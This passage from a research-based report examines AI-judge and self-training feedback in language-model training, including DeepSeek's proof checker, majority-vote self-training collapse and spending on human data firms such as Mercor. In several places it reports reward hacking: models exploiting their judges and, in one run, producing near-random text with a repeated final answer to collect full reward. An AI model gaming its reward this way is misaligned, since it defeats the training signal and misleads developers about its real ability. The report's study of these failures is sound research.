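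As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the checker needed labels for the new proofs. At first, mathematicians labelled them with the help of several AI analyses per proof. Shao and colleagues then noticed that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, and fully automated the labelling. The checker analysed each proof many times, and the second model voted on whether each reported error was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real error, it received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

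In the last two rounds of training, the automatic process replaced human labelling completely. Quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. People still set the standard, because both the checker and the second model were trained on human scores.

Mathematicians then marked the finished model's best proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The model would not have earned these marks by exploiting the checker, so the results are good evidence that training against an AI judge improved its real ability.

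They also required a lot of checking. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Repetition is very effective against random oversights, though it doesn't help with a flaw that the checker can never detect. If a single check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%. But if each check also has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, fewer than 4% of correct proofs will pass all 64, so it was essential to train the checker not to report errors that don't exist.

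Mathematics also suited this method because others can confirm an error in a proof once someone has pointed it out, whereas they cannot reliably confirm a flaw in a research proposal.

### Training on the model's own majority vote

The cheapest form of AI feedback uses no separate judge. The model answers a problem many times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math 7B attempt each problem 32 times and rewarded every attempt whose answer matched the most common one.

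Accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled. With two of the three training datasets, the model matched the best results of training with known answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, it kept pace at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that known answers eventually gave. It then got much worse, and by the end it was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earned full reward because the reward depended on whether the model's 32 answers to a problem agreed.

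Self-training can do more than make a model give its usual answer consistently. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math 7B's majority vote over 1,024 attempts was right on 51% of the problems. After training, its individual attempts were right 68% of the time, so it had learned to solve problems on which its majority vote had been wrong.

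But in larger runs, the same researchers found that performance rose and then fell with all five rewards they tested that were based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Even with the most stable settings they could find, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

### Do harder problems bring collapse sooner?

The evidence suggests that models collapse sooner on harder problems, although the number of problems also matters. On the easier MATH dataset, Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse only after more than two passes through the data. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, collapse came much later, and the model did about as well as one trained with known answers on the full set. They could identify the easy problems without labels by choosing those on which the model's attempts agreed most often.

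The easiest third is also a smaller dataset, and dataset size itself affects whether training collapses. He and colleagues trained a small model for 600 steps on datasets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and always collapsed with 512 or more. The model improved on other tests even after training on 32 problems where its majority answer was nearly always wrong.

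*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a theory that connects difficulty and dataset size. Some of a model's parameters mainly affect one problem, while others shift its answers to every problem, for example towards a particular number. While the model is undecided, a slight preference shared across problems can change many votes, and training on those votes strengthens the preference. Training also makes the model more confident about each problem, and the shared preference is less able to change confident answers. In a larger dataset, each problem receives a smaller share of the training, so the model stays undecided for longer and the shared preference has more time to grow.

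Collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G).

Here δ is the size of the first random shared preference, and λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer. G measures how undecided the model is at the start. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and three votes, G is 0.70 if the model gives its preferred answer 60% of the time, 0.14 at 70%, and zero from about 79% upward. Raising confidence from 60% to 70% therefore allows about five times as many problems before collapse. Models are usually less confident on harder problems, so the theory predicts that harder problems cause collapse sooner.

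In tests on a small language model, Ding found that removing the shared direction completely prevented collapse and that restoring it made the model collapse again. This supports the proposed mechanism. But the theory predicted individual runs poorly and underestimated how often the model would collapse.

The majority vote is also wrong much more often on harder problems, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training on a wrong vote makes the model more likely to give the same wrong answer again. The paper's method gives more weight to answers that have passed a check with an outside tool.

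Wrong majority votes don't necessarily harm training. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared how a model's parameters would change if it were trained on majority votes or on known answers. In five models, the two changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction on average. Each training step combines many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem. Even on problems where the majority was wrong, the combined update made correct answers more likely 82% of the time.

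The explanation is the difference between noise and bias. Wrong votes on unrelated problems push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. Wilson and colleagues found that reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random didn't change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length did. A reward model's preferences also recur from problem to problem, and its updates were measurably worse than those from known answers.

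These results describe single steps, and training with known answers still gave better final results. They also fit the pattern of early gains followed by collapse. A model's mistakes differ from problem to problem at first, but once it has learned to favour one answer, they are all biased toward it.

If so, a developer could buy correct answers only for problems where the votes are misleading. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests this in an ideal case where the researchers already know which votes are wrong. The method substantially reduced collapse on mathematics and logic puzzles, although one small model still tended to collapse without a penalty for drifting from its starting point. In practice, finding those problems is most of the difficulty, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

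### Buying only the easy labels

A developer could also collect labels only on easier problems and hope that the model applies what it learns to harder ones. Given the earlier price estimates, this would save a lot of money. Labels for hard problems are also less reliable. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) cites a set of difficult science questions with definite answers that people who had or were studying for a PhD got wrong up to 40% of the time.

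The same work found that easy examples can be almost as useful as hard ones. A model shown primary school problems with answers did almost as well on college problems as one shown college problems. An easy example with a correct answer may therefore be more useful than a hard one with a doubtful answer. The models may already have been able to solve many of the harder problems and needed the examples mainly to learn what sort of answer to give, rather than to gain new knowledge.

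*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained a judge on labelled solutions to easy mathematics problems, then used it to score a model's solutions to hard ones. This relies on the judge recognising good reasoning on problems harder than any it saw labelled. According to a summary by Shafayat and colleagues, a judge trained on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset helped models solve problems at levels 4 and 5.

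These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the problems they treated as hard were at most college level. The researchers could measure success because people already knew the answers. The gap in difficulty is much larger for a developer who trains a judge on routine proofs and applies it to research mathematics. That developer still needs some expert labels on the hard problems to find out whether the judge works there, but checking this takes far fewer labels than training does.

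### What kept training on course

DeepSeek's checker and the small judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment both learned from a more authoritative source. The main difference is that the small judges then stayed fixed while the assistants searched for their weaknesses, whereas DeepSeek gave its checker new labels for the improved writer's proofs and used a second model to test the checker's reasons. DeepSeek didn't publish a comparison run without these safeguards, so their exact contribution is unknown.

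Changing the judge during training isn't enough by itself. A majority vote also changes with the model at every step, but nothing makes it more accurate. When Shafayat and colleagues instead trained on fixed labels from the original model's votes, the results were about as good and training was more stable. A judge should therefore change only if something outside the model, such as expert scores or a reliable test, can show that it is improving.

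The outside check can be very simple when a task is easy to check. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target, as in the television game *Countdown*, and then judge their own solutions, which take a search to find but only arithmetic to check. The judge's accuracy fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit it, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. One version of the model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Training didn't collapse even though the model judged its own work, because arithmetic doesn't depend on how confident the model is. An untuned version was much less reliable and worked with only one of two sets of judging instructions.

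Limiting how far training goes also helps, but the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did little in these experiments. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't stop models from exploiting the judges that scored immediately. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

Stopping training early worked better, as long as the signal to stop didn't come from the judge. In the rubric experiments, the scores given by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, were still rising at the end of training, but the medical model's HealthBench score had peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no labels or outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising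 within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models' scores peaked.

A small set of trusted labels can serve the same purpose. On DAPO, known answers to 1% of the problems, or about 174, were enough to identify a good stopping point for self-training. If an expert spent an hour on each problem at $90 an hour, these labels would cost about $15,700, compared with almost $1.6 million for the whole dataset. But early stopping only preserves the best result that the judge's feedback has produced, which on DAPO was still about a quarter below what training with all the correct answers achieved.

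## What AI developers do in practice and what they still pay people for

Developers can run comparisons that outsiders can't, so their choices are also evidence about AI feedback. The leading companies use AI judges widely and also spend large sums on human work. They disclose very little about how they divide the judging between AI and people.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic uses both kinds of feedback. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists three jobs for workers hired through outside platforms: "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection is the original RLHF task of choosing between answers. According to Anthropic's notice on model training, human reviewers judge several answers to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. An Anthropic help page also describes AI feedback, in which Claude follows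 written principles such as "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy".

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models, from any developer, is unknown. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and preference data in the training set, but not who gave the preferences. The company's 2022 paper on constitutional training was more open and included exact counts of human and AI labels.

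OpenAI's research papers, such as those on its code reviewer and GDPval, cover particular tools and tests rather than a whole training run. According to SemiAnalysis, the experts who helped create GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. But GDPval measures finished models, so it isn't evidence of who judged the answers used to train them.

DeepSeek's account of its proof checker is more informative, because it shows where AI models took over the labelling from mathematicians. That checker was specialised for mathematics, though. Lambert describes a different kind of AI supervision for two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. At each company, separate teams trained specialist models, which then taught a single final model. The final model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. This feedback is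 much more detailed than one label per answer, but it requires a teacher that is already good at the task.

The coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model with an AI judge that gave hints instead of scores. Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. The judge checked records of the model's work for a list of common bugs. When it found one, it inserted a hint at that point in the record. The model then learned to continue without the hint the way it would have with the hint.

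Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets come from Nvidia's HelpSteer project. Tülu 3, an open project that Lambert helped to lead, is better known for its synthetic data, including an instruction set of about a million prompts. New teams often skip human data because it is expensive and hard to manage, and sellers' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish what they make with it. Public research therefore has much more material on AI feedback than on the best human feedback sold commercially.

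### AI feedback by default, human data as an advantage

Lambert's 2026 assessment is that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. The extent of the change depends on the kind of data:

- For example answers that a model learns to imitate, AI-written data has largely replaced human writing.
- For preferences between answers, academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, yet leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.
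- For evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but developers still need human labels to check them.

The academic results and the laboratories' behaviour don't necessarily conflict. Most of the academic comparisons involve short, easy tasks and human labels of ordinary quality, while a leading laboratory can buy better labels for harder work. Lambert suggests that the advantage could instead come from the prompts, or from what users reveal by their behaviour. A company with millions of real requests would then have an advantage over rivals without them, even if an AI judge labelled every answer.

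No study has determined the best mix of human and AI feedback across all domains. Experiments in which people handle the difficult items cover only a few kinds of task, and academic researchers rarely have access to high-quality human data. Lambert's account is an informed impression from someone who builds open models, and it isn't based on the laboratories' internal records.

Some human feedback is also free. ChatGPT sometimes has users pick the better of two answers, and other products have buttons to approve or disapprove of an answer. Lambert notes that companies may use this feedback for training or only to compare models. Either way, figures for spending on human data don't include it.

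### Billions of dollars for human data

There are no good statistics on this spending. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, reports that investors and insiders roughly estimate it at more than $10 billion in a single year, most of it from about five companies.

The clearest figures are for Mercor, which started as a recruitment service in 2023 and now hires professionals to produce training data. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported, citing the company's financial documents, that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this, or nearly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

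Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) reached $3 billion at the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

Handshake, a job site that moved into training data, is growing as quickly as Mercor. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in April, up from $550 million at the start of the year. Surge AI, another large rival of Mercor, specialises in expert preference data, so human comparisons still have a market.

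Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same documents by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The company expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors. Sales could therefore keep growing for some time after payments to contractors level off.

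AI developers spend far more on computing than on human experts. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and reinforcement learning environments (simulated workplaces where a model can practise tasks), and $8 billion by 2030. In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. By these figures, OpenAI's planned 2025 spending on experts and environments was about a tenth of its spending on research computing that year.

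### From choosing answers to writing tests

Much of this money pays for work other than choosing between two answers, such as creating tests. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. It traces the change to a worry that training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Programming was an exception because software could test the results, so AI companies began paying professionals to create tests for other kinds of work.

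On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote requests that a user might make, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Some projects accept only what workers call "stumpers", which are requests that a current model fails to handle. One worker tried to find them by asking models to build dashboards for managing a shop's stock.

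Other projects create imaginary companies. A team of consultants or bankers might spend days writing at least a hundred emails, forecasts and meeting notes for a mining firm considering a move into data centres. A second team uses these documents to devise tasks that an AI agent fails, then writes the reference answers and rubrics.

People still judge answers. Some workers 凤凰网 interviewed scored chatbot answers against a rubric, and others scored the rubrics themselves. In 2025, contractors were still rating Google's AI products. One had to read, check and rate about 500 words in 15 minutes, half the time she was originally allowed.

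Developers want difficult tasks because the usual training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Several wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time on a new task, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Tasks therefore become less useful as the model improves, much as preference labels do, and developers have to keep buying new ones.

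Interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a faulty task wastes more than its purchase price. Buying more expensive tasks can therefore save money if fewer of them are faulty. If, for example, 30% of $200 tasks were faulty but only 5% of $1,000 tasks were, each sound task would cost about $3,710 from the cheap supplier and $3,580 from the expensive one, including computing.

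### One rubric, 1,280 judgements

An expert who writes a rubric makes decisions that an AI judge can apply many times. For example, one expert might spend two hours writing a rubric for a prompt and another might spend an hour checking it, which costs $270 at $90 an hour. If the model returns to the prompt 20 times during training and writes 64 answers each time, the AI judge can use that rubric to grade all 1,280 answers.

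An AI judge scores every answer, each time reading 5,000 tokens, including the answer and the rubric, and writing 1,000. One judgement costs 8 cents at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), or 2 cents with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5. An expert who spent ten minutes on each answer would cost $15 per judgement.

| | Experts judge every answer | Expert rubric, Fable 5.2 judges | Expert rubric, Sonnet 5.5 judges |
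|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 213 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Cost of experts | $19,200 | $270 | $270 |
| Cost of AI judging | $0 | $102 | $26 |
| Total cost | $19,200 | $372 | $296 |
| Experts' share of the cost | 100% | 73% | 91% |

With a rubric, the AI judge makes all 1,280 judgements, but most of the money is still spent on human work. Switching to a cheaper judge makes human work an even larger share of the total cost. A developer could therefore get all its feedback from AI and still spend a lot on human work.

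The first column is an extreme case, since a developer without an AI judge would more likely train a reward model on a few expert labels. The rubric costs as much as 18 expert labels, so it isn't always cheaper. Its value depends on how well the AI judge applies it.

### Why spending on people can rise

The annualised revenue of Mercor, which AI developers pay for human work, roughly quadrupled in ten months. If AI feedback could replace everything that people contribute, developers should need fewer people as AI judges become better and cheaper, so it seems clear that AI models can't yet replace everything developers buy from such companies. But this doesn't mean that people judge answers better than AI models do, because spending could rise for several other reasons.

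One is that cheap AI judging makes expert criteria more valuable. In the example above, a rubric reduces the expert time per prompt from 213 hours to 3. If developers were already paying experts to judge every answer, switching to rubrics would reduce total expert work unless they trained on at least 71 times as many prompts. But hardly any developers would have paid experts $19,200 per prompt to do this. Most of the demand for rubrics could therefore be new work that is worth paying for only because AI judges are cheap.

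Developers may also be paying for tasks rather than feedback. When they pay an engineer to write a programming problem with a full set of tests, a program then scores the model's answers, so that spending is not evidence for or against AI judges. Barber and Denain report that established data companies, including Mercor and Surge, now sell environments as well as human labels. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, a company that builds environments.

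Training budgets have also grown overall. If OpenAI's research computing doubles in a year, its spending on human data could double too without that data becoming more important. Because human data costs much less than computing, a developer might buy it as a precaution even if it probably adds little. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that never helps train a final model.

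One company's revenue is an even weaker guide, because the company may be winning customers from its rivals or losing them for unrelated reasons. Mercor, for example, lost Meta as a client after a security breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

A fall in the data companies' revenue wouldn't prove that AI feedback had replaced people. Developers could hire their own experts, and one founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently brought much more of this work in-house. A columnist at The Information expects the boom to fade because the data companies have no lasting advantage over their competitors, a reason unrelated to the quality of AI judges.

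Data companies' sales may understate how much human work Chinese models need, since the laboratories' own employees may be doing it. One Chinese data company reached a $1 billion valuation with only $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes, reports that Chinese laboratories find the data they can buy rather poor and prefer to make their own. ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house annotation teams.

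### Secret contracts and interested sellers

The published revenue figures combine human comparisons, rubrics, tasks and tests of finished models. Separate figures for each type would be better evidence. Rising demand for human comparisons on tasks that AI judges can already label would suggest that developers find human judgement better, while more demand for rubrics would suggest that people and AI judges work well together.

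The workers usually can't say who is buying their work or how it will be used. Mercor's managers refer to the buyer only as "the client", and contracts forbid workers to name it even if they find out who it is. A worker who scores answers may not know whether the scores will be used to train a model, test it or check an AI judge.

Most public claims about future demand come from companies that profit from it. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He may be right, since tasks eventually stop being useful and developers keep extending training to new professions, but he made the argument while announcing an investment in the company. Some data companies have also publicly named customers they had never worked with, according to Lambert.

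*Human Resources Director* points out that data companies have mixed incentives, because they need models to improve enough to prove that the data works, but not so much that clients stop buying it. One language specialist said that a model learned her corrections within about a week, after which they were no longer needed. Her experience contradicts Foody's prediction unless she has harder corrections to move on to.

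Even the data that developers buy as human work may come partly from AI. After her time limit fell from eight hours to three and a half, the worker who wrote the stock management tasks turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to change her prompts so that the models couldn't answer them. Data companies forbid this, but a researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain called it one of the main problems in managing contractors. Developers therefore pay expert prices for some AI output.
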